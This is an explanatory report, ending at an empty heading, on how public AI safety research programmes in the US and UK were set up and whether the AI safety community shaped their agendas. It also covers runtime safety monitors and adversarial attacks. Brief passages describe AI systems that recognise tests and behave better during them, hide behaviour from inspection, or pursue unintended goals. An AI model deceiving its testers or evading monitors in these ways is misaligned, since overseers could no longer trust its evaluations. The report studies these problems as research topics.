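# Public AI safety research programmes: where their agendas came from and what they have produced

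## What are the public AI safety research programmes, and how can one tell who shaped them?

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether they malfunction, are misused or pursue goals that nobody meant them to have. Universities, AI companies and private donors paid for most of the early work on the most serious of these risks. Since 2023 a few governments, mainly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, have also set aside money, and some of their budgets now exceed what private donors spend. According to Transformer's July 2025 article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder in the field spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. By then the British research agency ARIA had committed £59 million to a single programme, to be spent over several years.

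Each public programme has an agenda, a written statement of the research questions it will and won't fund. Parts of these agendas resemble ideas that had circulated for years among a fairly small group of researchers and donors outside government. People disagree about whether this group influenced what governments funded or governments arrived at similar ideas in other ways.

### The AI safety community and its largest funder

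The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that worked on catastrophic risk from advanced AI before governments did. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, or to the online forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Its research groups include the non-profits Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Some people are hard to classify. Yoshua Bengio, for example, made his name in deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award for it, but he now advises the British government on AI risk and has founded a safety non-profit, LawZero. Counting him as a member of the community, rather than as an academic computer scientist, makes its reach look a good deal wider.

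Open Philanthropy is the funder behind the $12 million figure and, as Transformer disclosed, Transformer's main funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so earlier documents use the old name. When it announced the change, it said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 to AI and other causes, from global health to farm animals (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

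### The four cases

The American case is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a grant programme of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research. It opened in February 2023 with a solicitation, the public document that invites proposals and sets their scope, size and rules. The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on systems with machine-learned components, in fields such as medicine and autonomous vehicles, and named Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners.

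ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British non-departmental public body. A ministry sponsors it but does not choose its projects. ARIA (2024) puts its backing at £800 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme opened to applicants in 2024 with £59 million. ARIA described the programme's original aim as building a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

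The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, funds outside researchers through several schemes. Its *Grants* page describes a first round of 20 projects on systemic risks, and a Challenge Fund that opened in March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by the time the institute announced the scheme's first 60 awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

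The British institute also belongs to the fourth case, the national safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the think tank IAPS, describes the earliest of these (in Britain, the United States and Japan) as technical government bodies with a mandate on advanced AI and no power to regulate. The British and American governments announced theirs in November 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, a November 2026 report by WSOC-TV.

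### Alignment and formal verification

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, including when the system is more capable than the people who oversee it. Usage varies, even within the AI Security Institute. The Institute includes keeping AI "under human oversight and control" when it describes the Alignment Project, but it lists control as a separate in-house research area, concerned with managing systems that are already somewhat misaligned. Any total for public spending on alignment therefore depends on which definition is used.

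Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a precisely stated property. Testing a braking controller on ten thousand simulated roads shows how it behaved on those roads, whereas a proof covers every road that fits the stated assumptions, but no others. ARIA originally planned to use such proofs, together with scientific models of the world, to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantee that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. National Science Foundation officials were more doubtful. They warned in the call for proposals that verifying a learned component for all possible inputs "may be difficult, if not impossible", and they accepted rigorous empirical evidence as well as proof.

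### Four ways to write a research agenda

National Science Foundation (NSF) officials publish a call for proposals, researchers respond, and a programme officer usually sends each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. The officer weighs their ratings and makes a recommendation to a division director. Reviewers have real influence, but only over proposals that fit the call, so whoever controls its wording has more influence than they do. For instance, the NSF ruled out research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries, and no review panel could reverse that, however good the proposal.

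ARIA gives most of the power to shape a programme to one person, the programme director. By ARIA's account, the director picks an area, gathers comments from researchers and publishes a thesis that sets out the programme's objectives and approach. The director then allocates the money, according to ARIA's *How we work*. Outside experts review the bids. For one part of Safeguarded AI, ARIA required at least three reviewers besides the director, two of them from outside the agency, but gave none of them the power to advance or reject an applicant. The director recommends a portfolio, defends it before colleagues and withdraws where there is a conflict of interest, and the chief executive approves the result. While the bill to create ARIA was before Parliament, the responsible ministry said that it would not set criteria for funding decisions or for programme managers' goals, in an answer reproduced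 by Parallel Parliament. The main way to influence an ARIA agenda is therefore to influence the director or the choice of director.

A safety institute can skip the call because its own staff choose the questions and do the work. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with an initial £100 million, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ian Hogarth, the investor who led the taskforce, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers can still add to such a body's agenda at short notice. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed the institute to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, as reported in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The institute also advises ministers. Burnham cited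 its view that AI capabilities could outrun human oversight, and he had its directors publish the letter in which they briefed him (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

The Alignment Project pools public money with outside money, and its backers include the Canadian and Australian institutes, ARIA, the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and philanthropic funds. The British institute runs the selection and shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications. Institute staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The institute's researchers can therefore affect what a proposal contains as well as whether it wins. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said that its money would not influence the selection,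 according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. That assurance comes from the donor itself, and it does not rule out the possibility that people who run a pooled fund might avoid topics their backers would dislike.

### Four channels of influence

Outsiders can affect a public agenda through money, authorship of the text, staff and advisers, and concepts that officials borrow, and each of these leaves different evidence.

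Funding is the easiest form of involvement to trace. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, equal to a quarter of the sum in the call, under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy wanted the programme to exist, but not that it chose the research questions. To establish that, one would need to know whether the offer came before NSF had settled on the topic, and whether Open Philanthropy could have withdrawn over the wording of the call. The published rules mostly concern later stages. NSF let the programme's two donors observe the peer review and see proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries, but it made the award decisions itself and barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal.

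Authorship is easiest to establish at ARIA. The agency credits the design of Safeguarded AI to its programme director David Dalrymple, known as davidad, and says he had spent five years on a vision of how mathematics could guarantee reliable AI. Readers can compare his earlier writings with the programme's thesis. NSF listed four programme directors from three divisions of its computing directorate as contacts for its call, but they did not necessarily write it. The statement that the programme "builds on the joint goals" of the agency and the donors is consistent with either side having drafted the text. Early drafts, correspondence or the recollections of those involved would be better evidence.

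The evidence on staff and advisers consists of their names and careers, and Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce published an unusually full list in September 2023 (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Its advisory board included Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, and its researchers had experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft. It had also signed up Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals as collaborators. These links point to the AI safety community, but the board also included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the deputy national security adviser and the chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The research director, Yarin Gal, came from a machine learning group at Oxford, and Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, led the work with the security firm Trail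 of Bits. Such a list shows who had the opportunity to shape the agenda. Evidence that a particular person did shape it would be a line of research that began when that person arrived, or that officials dropped when that person left.

Concepts can spread without any payment or appointment, and the evidence for this is in the texts, as citations, peculiar terms, or the same unusual way of dividing up a problem. Rare ideas are stronger evidence than common ones. The word "robustness" in a call for proposals is almost no evidence, because engineers of every kind use it. NSF's list of undesirable behaviours also includes "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a better clue, since that worry is central to the alignment literature. But the worry could also come from ordinary programming, where people have always had to deal with software that does exactly what a faulty specification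 told it to do.

### What would governments have funded anyway?

Two groups may share an idea because one took it from the other or because both took it from an older source. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed methods for proving programs correct. An official who writes a call for research on provably safe AI could therefore have met the idea on a safety forum or in an undergraduate course on software.

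The useful comparison is therefore with what would have happened without the safety community. Nobody can observe that directly, but one can look at what the same agency funded before the community had any contact with it, and at what similar agencies without such contact were funding at the time. The successful applicants' earlier papers show whether they were already doing the work under another grant.

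The effect of Open Philanthropy's $5 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems can depend greatly on what NSF would have funded without it. Suppose that NSF put up the other $15 million. If NSF would have spent that money on the same questions anyway, Open Philanthropy increased the funding for them by a third. If NSF would have spent it on an unrelated part of computer science, the $5 million also redirected $15 million of public money.

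It is harder to imagine what the British taskforce would have done with different people, because so little was in place. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce report that when he arrived in June 2023, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. He had an interest in making the starting point look low. But if his description is roughly right, newcomers had almost no in-house agenda to displace, and the first people to join mattered more than they would have at NSF.

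Funders sometimes ask applicants whether their research would happen without the funding. The AI Security Institute, for example, wanted its Challenge Fund to support research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The answers are weak evidence because applicants have every reason to say they need the money. They also concern single projects, so they cannot show whether the institute would have picked the same priority areas with different staff.

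### The call, the awards and the work

The people who shape a funding call may have no influence beyond it. The Alignment Project funds research on how to keep very capable systems under human control, a problem the safety community had long worked on. Yet the winners the AI Security Institute chose to highlight include not only Bengio's LawZero but also the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who bring the theory of incentives and information, and a Stanford team that works on the mathematics of training. One therefore has to check both the call, to see the community's influence on the question, and the grantees, to see how many outsiders are working on it.

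Awards should differ most from the call for proposals at NSF, where different people write the rules and judge the bids, and least at ARIA, where one director does most of both. After the award, researchers may carry on with what they had planned and describe it in the funder's vocabulary. How far they can do this depends on the terms of the grant. NSF makes standard grants and asks for a report each year. The Challenge Fund pays monthly in arrears against milestones and holds regular meetings, and ARIA takes an active part in managing its projects. The British funders therefore have more chances to notice and respond when work drifts from the agenda.

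## What safety research did governments fund without the safety community?

Long before 2023, governments funded research on whether people can trust learning machines with physical tasks such as driving and flying. Much of this work came out of formal verification and control engineering, the study of how to keep a machine such as an aircraft on its intended course. Four programmes with no known involvement from the AI safety community provide a baseline for the later ones. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran Assured Autonomy and Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The National Science Foundation ran Cyber-Physical Systems, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British university research, ran Trustworthy Autonomous Systems.

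### Assured Autonomy

DARPA announced the Assured Autonomy programme in August 2017 (DARPA, 2017). It covered learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines with at least one component that gets its behaviour from training. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* gives the goal as "continual assurance". Engineers would provisionally establish at design time that a machine was safe and worked correctly, then keep checking as the machine and its surroundings changed.

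The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, used brakes to explain the difficulty to prospective applicants. Engineers knew how to assure the safety of an electronic brake that a driver operates with a pedal. They could not do the same for a car that brakes by itself, because a neural network interprets the camera image and the controller learns how the car responds. Testing alone would not be enough. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, cited a RAND estimate of 11 billion miles of driving, which would take 500 years and cost $6 billion.

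His plan started from the assurance case, an argument, based on evidence such as proofs and test results, that a system is safe. When a system has a learned component, some of that evidence holds only under certain conditions, for instance that the road resembles the roads in the training data. Neema therefore wanted some teams to build design and verification tools, others to build monitors that check these conditions while the machine runs, and others to update the assurance case using the monitors' results. Another group would supply vehicles for experiments. As an example of the scale he intended, Neema suggested that by the last phase the tools should handle systems with four to six learned components, and the monitors should use no more than 10% of the machine's computing resources.

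DARPA put $15.7 million into the programme in the 2018 financial year and $17.5 million in 2019, and requested $25.6 million for 2020, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). The first two years cost more than the $20 million that the National Science Foundation and its donors offered for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. Neema's schedule ran from 2018 to 2022, but a federal record in HigherGov's *FA875018C0092* shows that the end date of one contract moved from May 2022 to September 2024 and its potential value rose from about $10 million to $12.6 million.

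The first phase lasted 18 months and ended with tests on real vehicles. Teams from the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies worked with Boeing on a small aircraft that had to taxi along an airfield by itself. Their software steered the aircraft around an obstacle and, when the experimenters obscured the camera feed, stopped it until it could safely continue. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) also describes tests on an army off-road vehicle and an underwater vehicle. It is the agency's account of its own programme and doesn't give the number of trials or the failure rate. Neema said that the tools needed more work before anyone could use them in the field.

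### Safe sets, monitors and backups

An aircraft that stops when its camera fails follows a pattern older than deep learning. Engineers first describe the machine's state with a few numbers, such as its position and speed, and mark the states that count as accidents. A state can be accident-free and still make a crash unavoidable, as when a car is one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 100 km/h. Engineers therefore look for a safe set, which is a collection of accident-free states that the machine can always stay within by taking some available action. Let *x* be the current state, *u* an action, *w* a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) the state that follows. A set *S* of accident-free states is safe if, for every *x* in *S*, there is an action *u* such that *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) is also in *S* for every disturbance *w* that the engineers allow for.

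Once engineers have found such a set, they need to keep a complex controller inside it. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a widely used solution in the 1990s, the Simplex architecture. It pairs the complex controller, which performs well, with a simple backup that engineers have proved or thoroughly tested to be safe. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge while the backup could still take over safely, and otherwise switches to the backup. Engineers then don't need to prove anything about the complex controller, which makes the arrangement attractive when that controller is a neural network.

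The US Air Force calls the general approach runtime assurance and also dates it to the 1990s, in a call for proposals reproduced in HigherGov's *Innovative Concepts for Runtime Assurance Technologies*. The defence contractor MTSI sells software of this kind and advertises it in *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive* as "a safety net around untrusted systems".

For example, a learned controller might drive a car that keeps its distance from a lorry, with both vehicles travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any of the four programmes. Every half-second, a monitor checks the controller's next command. The monitor assumes that the lorry could brake at any moment at up to 8 m/s², while the car's backup, which only brakes, can reach 5 m/s².

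- The lorry would need 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop.
- If the car holds its speed for half a second and the backup then brakes, the car covers 10 metres and then 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres, which makes 50. The gap must be at least 50 − 25 = 25 metres.
- If the car instead accelerates at 2 m/s² for that half-second, it covers 10.25 metres, reaches 21 metres per second and needs another 44.1 metres to stop. The gap must be at least 29.35 metres.

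If the gap is 27 metres, the monitor lets the learned controller hold its speed. If the controller commands acceleration, the monitor hands over to the backup, which brakes until there is enough room again. The monitor approves a command only if the backup could still prevent a collision afterwards, so the car never reaches a state that the backup can't handle, whatever the neural network outputs and even if its training went badly wrong. ARIA's gatekeeper has a similar function, though for a much wider range of actions.

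The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If worn brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 35 metres, and at 27 metres it can hit the lorry even though the monitor approved every command. The monitor also needs to be given the size of the gap, and if a neural network estimates this from camera images, the network's mistakes carry over to the monitor. Researchers have therefore built monitors that check for unfamiliar inputs as well as dangerous commands. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes monitors that flag anomalous inputs to a network, and its test cases include airport images and an underwater vehicle.

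### GARD and attacks on a model's inputs

Assured Autonomy focused mainly on accidents, whereas GARD dealt with deliberate attacks. DARPA invited proposals for GARD, a 48-month programme, in February 2019 and did not specify the size of the awards. It wanted a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a realistic way to test those defences.

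In DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), "deception" means an attacker fooling a model, for example by putting stickers on a street sign so that a car's vision system misreads it, or by slipping corrupted examples into the training data. The document describes an arms race that the defenders were losing, because most defences worked only against particular attacks and researchers kept finding new attacks.

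DARPA judged a defence mainly by the share of lost accuracy it restored. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, an attack cuts this to 10%, and a defence raises it to 34%. The defence has restored 24 of the 80 lost percentage points, a score of 0.3. Teams had to beat 0.3 in the first phase and 0.95 in the last. In this example, beating 0.95 would mean the classifier was right more than 86% of the time under attack.

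GARD's best-known product is Armory, a public software testbed in which researchers can run known attacks against their defences. Armory makes it easier to compare defences, but it isn't the general defence DARPA hoped for. The National Science Foundation later excluded adversarial attacks from its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call, so GARD is a precedent for public spending on AI robustness more than for the topics in that call.

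### The two civilian programmes

The National Science Foundation has run Cyber-Physical Systems since the late 2000s, spending tens of millions of dollars a year. The programme pays for the basic research that engineers need to build complex computer-controlled machines, some of which must behave in provable ways. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) says that safety and robustness became more central to the programme as these machines began to learn and to act with less supervision. One result of the programme is VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulations for situations in which a system with learned components breaks its specification. The Berkeley researchers who built VerifAI and used it in the Boeing tests had both civilian money from Cyber-Physical Systems and military money from Assured Autonomy.

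UKRI started Trustworthy Autonomous Systems in 2020 with £33 million. The University of Southampton led a central hub, and groups at other universities each took one theme, such as resilience, security or verifiability. UKRI wanted autonomous systems that deserved trust and that the public would trust, so lawyers and social scientists worked alongside engineers. At York, for example, researchers developed a language for writing the social, legal and ethical rules that a robot should follow, with a tool that finds conflicts between the rules. As with braking curves, though the subject is quite different, people state in advance what the machine may do and then check that it complies.

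### "Learning-enabled" and "assurance" before 2023

The headline of DARPA's August 2017 announcement said the agency sought to "Guarantee Safety of Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems". More than five years later, the National Science Foundation chose a similar title, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. "Assurance" was equally established. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, used both terms in *Assured Autonomy* (2022), and a month later DARPA (2022) invited proposals for another programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. However, Purdue University's *Assured autonomy* (2023) noted that the phrase still had no commonly accepted definition.

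Engineers in this tradition knew about the AI safety literature but treated it as a neighbouring field. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) give it a short section of its own in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They trace its popularity to a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and they name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the AI safety community, among its supporters. They object that this literature concerns agents in artificial environments more than physical robots, but they expect its methods would help if developers applied them during training.

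"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (when a system earns its reward in a way that its designers did not intend), scalable supervision, safe exploration and distributional shift. Neema's 2017 plan covers problems similar to the last two. He wanted learning algorithms that respect safety constraints, and monitors that detect when a machine's surroundings no longer resemble its training data. He did not necessarily take these topics from the AI safety literature, even though his plan came later. Statisticians had studied changes in data for years, and Neema illustrated the point with a picture from a company's January 2014 blog post. Safe exploration and distributional shift in a later call are therefore poor evidence of the AI safety community's influence. Reward hacking and scalable supervision are better evidence,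 since neither appears in Neema's plan.

### What the programmes left out

Neither DARPA programme document deals with a model that deceives its testers. GARD concerns attempts to deceive the model. In Assured Autonomy, Neema asked for simulations that would provoke unexpected behaviour, and the results would count as evidence of how the machine would behave later. That inference fails if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. A Simplex monitor offers partial protection, because it blocks a dangerous command whatever the reason behind it. But it works only where engineers can specify which states are dangerous and where a simple action such as braking is a safe response. Systems that write software or give advice rarely meet either condition.

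The documents also assume that people can tell good behaviour from bad. One of Neema's examples was a robotic ship that had to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Even if the ship navigated better than any human captain, an inspector could still check whether it gave way when it should. Oversight becomes much harder when people cannot assess the work an AI system produces, such as a long computer program with a subtle flaw. Nothing in Assured Autonomy or GARD addresses this problem.

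GARD did not cover catastrophic misuse either. Its attacker is an outsider who makes someone else's model fail, whereas a person who asks a model for help with a biological weapon wants it to work well. DARPA excluded the general use of AI in adversarial contexts from GARD as a broad problem that belonged in other programmes. Neema quoted a warning by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, about "high-regret, unintended consequences", but the board was writing about whether the military could trust its own autonomous systems.

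The evidence is weaker for Cyber-Physical Systems and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems because each funded many projects, a few of which may have touched on these subjects. But both programmes' stated aims concern machines that do well-understood jobs in the physical world.

DARPA had practical reasons for these omissions. In 2017 no AI system could write a substantial program or give useful advice about pathogens, and the armed forces wanted vehicles. Scalable supervision had been in print since 2016, so ignorance of the ideas is a less likely explanation. By early 2023 the technology had changed too, and ChatGPT had been public for a few months. An official who added such topics to a call then may have been influenced by the AI safety community, or just by using ChatGPT.

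## How did the NSF programme come about, and whose ideas are in its call?

NSF published its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems on 27 February 2023. A member of the AI safety community, announcing the call to the others, said it had followed a year of negotiation. The talks would therefore have started in early 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so ChatGPT probably didn't inspire the programme. The same person called Open Philanthropy's support essential, but didn't say who had negotiated or who had made the first approach. Both claims rest on this one account, from someone who was pleased with the result.

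Open Philanthropy said NSF would regrant its $5 million to projects seeking ways to "guarantee the safety of machine learning systems". NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two financial years. Each year it would make up to five smaller awards, of at most $800,000 over three years, and up to four larger ones, of at most $1.5 million over four years. If NSF made all 18 awards at their maximum size, they would use the whole budget, and Open Philanthropy's quarter would pay for four or five of them. Only American universities and non-profit research organisations could apply, so the money could not go to AI companies or to researchers abroad.

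These sums were small for NSF, which spent about $8.5 billion a year, but large for the AI safety community, whose members cited an estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on AI safety in 2020.

### The attempt at the Convergence Accelerator

Other members of the community tried a different route into NSF at about the same time. NSF had asked the public to suggest 2023 topics for its Convergence Accelerator, which pays teams from several fields to turn research into practical tools. In a January 2022 post, *Action*, Murphy (2022) asked forum readers to help get AI safety chosen. He was coordinating responses with others and wanted volunteers for a few small tasks over the next five weeks. He thought success could add millions of dollars to the funding available in 2023.

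Some readers thought the campaign was a mistake. They argued that private donors already had more money than good researchers to give it to, and that the Accelerator's roughly $12.5 million would change little. One critic knew several researchers who had taken government grants and regretted it because the grants had distorted their work. He thought NSF money had helped to derail nanotechnology, and worried that prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI might encourage a race to build it. Others feared that universities would settle on the current way of thinking about the problem and be slow to accept a better one.

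Supporters replied that an NSF grant would mark AI safety as a legitimate subject for academics and officials. They also thought the community exaggerated the bad incentives in universities and undervalued bringing in many intelligent people to work on the problem.

The campaign failed, and NSF chose water, chemical sensing and designs inspired by biology as the Accelerator's topics for 2023. When NSF released the call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, forum members had to ask one another whether it was part of the Accelerator, which suggests that the public campaign and the negotiation ran separately.

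### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda, is the best clue to what the negotiators had in mind. It sets out four areas of work. "Robustness" means withstanding rare events and attacks, and "monitoring" means spotting hazards and finding out what a model can do. "Alignment" covers the choice and pursuit of a system's goals. "Systemic safety" uses machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, for example by strengthening cybersecurity.

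The paper came out of both the AI safety community and mainstream computer science. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, was then a doctoral student at Berkeley with fellowships from NSF and Open Philanthropy. When Hendrycks (2023) summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, he was director of the Center for AI Safety. Two of his co-authors, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, had helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which the new paper revised and expanded. The fourth author, Nicholas Carlini of Google, is known for breaking defences against adversarial attacks.

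Much of the call's introduction resembles the paper.

| Subject | National Science Foundation | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Why safety matters now | AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and work in "high-stakes settings" | Systems are "rapidly increasing in size", "acquiring new capabilities" and "deployed in high-stakes settings" |
| Older research goals | Safety requires more than "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability" | The field should look beyond "accuracy, speed, and scalability" |
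| Weakness of testing | Developers evaluate systems "pointwise", which gives "limited assurance" | Developers test systems "pointwise", which has "limited effectiveness" |
| Rare events | "Extreme events", "tail-risks" and "unknown unknowns" | "Black Swans", "tail risks" and "unknown unknowns" |
| Monitoring | Watching for "anomalous system behaviors, including during deployment" | Anomaly detectors that warn operators and flag misuse |
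| Looking inside models | "Reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic" | Tools to inspect models and predict their capabilities from their weights |
| Wrong goals | "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Competent errors", such as booking a flight to the wrong destination |

The first three rows are the strongest evidence of borrowing. Two groups might independently decide that AI needs to be safer because it is spreading, but they are much less likely to open their documents with the same three reasons in the same order and nearly the same words. "Pointwise" is also an unusual term for testing on individual cases. Whoever drafted the introduction had very probably read the paper, or worked with someone who had.

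That person need not have been a donor or a member of the AI safety community. NSF officials read machine learning papers, and this one had prominent authors. Wording can also spread widely among people who don't share the concerns behind it. Applicants later borrowed wording from the call in the same way. For example, CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems, hosts the abstract of a funded project that promises robustness to "extreme events" and monitoring for "anomalous and unsafe behavior".

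The phrase "unknown unknowns" is weak evidence of where the call's ideas came from, since engineers used it before Donald Rumsfeld made it famous in 2002. "Tail risks" is a common term in finance. Anomaly detection is an old subject in statistics, and DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme had already funded monitors of this kind.

The phrase about unintended objectives is more distinctive when read beside the paper. In an ordinary program, a wrong result often comes from a wrong instruction. A learned system can go wrong even when its developers rewarded the right thing, because more than one goal can fit the same training examples. Suppose a digital assistant learns to book travel from the records of a user who always flies to Boston. "Book the flight the user asks for" and "book a flight to Boston" fit those records equally well. If the assistant has learned the second goal and the user asks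 for Denver, it will handle the payment and the seat correctly but book a flight to Boston. A test of whether it can book flights would not reveal the problem.

NSF's interest in reverse-engineering models also goes beyond the earlier public programmes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to inspect models partly because an AI agent might learn to hide its behaviour. They cited as precedents simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" when monitored and Volkswagen cars that evaded emissions tests. NSF asked for methods to find unexpected behaviour that "black-box testing" (testing that looks only at inputs and outputs) would miss. Such methods could help catch a model that deceives its testers, a problem neither DARPA programme had dealt with, but NSF does not mention deception in its description of the programme.

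### What NSF left out

The call leaves out much of the paper. It does not cover teaching machines human values, agents that seek power, or people who use AI to design weapons. The programme description does not use the word "alignment" or mention scalable supervision, the problem of overseeing work that people cannot easily check.

Some of the translation into academic language happened before NSF was involved. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author said that he and his colleagues had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper does refer to "permanent catastrophes", but in an appendix that ranks research problems. The call doesn't mention catastrophe, but that is poor evidence of whether people worried about catastrophe had a part in it. They might have left the subject out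 to suit academic readers, and an official with no interest in it would also have left it out.

Open Philanthropy, the donor, was more direct in its own 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research, which began with the prospect of human-level AI within a decade and the risk that such systems might be misaligned. AI progressed rapidly in the two years between the documents, so the timing may explain part of the difference. But a researcher who read only NSF's call would not have learned that one of its backers was worried about AI systems with goals of their own.

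### What applicants had to show

The rules for proposals draw on a different tradition, formal verification. NSF required every applicant to state in plain English what it would mean for the whole system to be safe, and to identify the assumptions about the environment on which that safety depended. Applicants also had to offer "automated/semi-automated/interactive techniques" for checking this. The phrase is familiar from formal verification, where some tools find proofs by themselves and others need a person's guidance. NSF's list of acceptable mathematical methods included program analysis, semantics, synthesis and verification.

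A hypothetical proposal for an insulin pump shows how the rules work. In the pump, a neural network predicts the patient's blood sugar and a controller sets the dose.

- The safety property is that the pump never delivers a dose that takes the patient's blood sugar below 70 mg/dL.
- The assumptions are that the glucose sensor is accurate to within 10% and that the patient enters every meal within 15 minutes.
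- The technique is a program that calculates the lowest blood sugar that could follow each dose under those assumptions.
- To validate the technique, the team runs it on thousands of simulated patients and then on a prototype pump.

The property must cover the whole pump, because accurate predictions from the network don't help if the controller misuses them. As in Assured Autonomy, the guarantee holds only under the stated assumptions, so it no longer applies if the sensor is wrong by 20%.

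NSF required more than a good score on a fixed set of tests. If a dangerous situation arises on one day in 10,000, a test set of 3,000 randomly chosen days has a (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 74% chance of containing no such day, so a pump could pass every test without encountering that situation. NSF therefore wanted applicants to generate data systematically from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions. For the pump, that would mean simulating many more faulty sensors and forgotten meals than a typical patient experiences.

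Hendrycks and colleagues had less confidence in the older methods. They expected that safety techniques for ordinary software would not carry over to machine learning, just as techniques for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software. They also noted that a flaw in a proof of the four colour theorem went undetected for years. NSF's call combines this caution with the formal tradition's demand for precision. NSF accepts that verification for all possible inputs may be impossible, but still requires applicants to specify the guarantee exactly.

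The engineering tradition had more weight in the competition. Most of the wording that resembles *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is in the call's introduction, which explains why the research matters. The engineering requirements were binding, since each proposal had to contain four labelled sections, "Components", "Rationale", "Safety Plan" and "Validation", and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Reviewers also used the four headings as criteria, alongside NSF's usual tests of intellectual merit and benefit to society. None of the four mentions unintended objectives or the inner workings of models.

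These rules favoured applicants who already thought in terms of assumptions and specifications. A team with a self-driving car could fill in the sections easily, while a team that wanted to find out what a language model had learned would first have to invent a safety property for the whole system. NSF made room for such work by including "foundational learning-based systems" that others might later apply in many fields, a description that fits large language models. But the fields it named were medicine, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines.

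The backgrounds of the programme's officials help to explain the emphasis. Of the four contacts NSF listed, Pavithra Prabhakar had worked on verifying cyber-physical systems, Anindya Banerjee had worked on verifying programs, and David Corman had managed the Cyber-Physical Systems programme. They would have known how to write such requirements without a donor's help.

### Competing accounts of the programme's purpose

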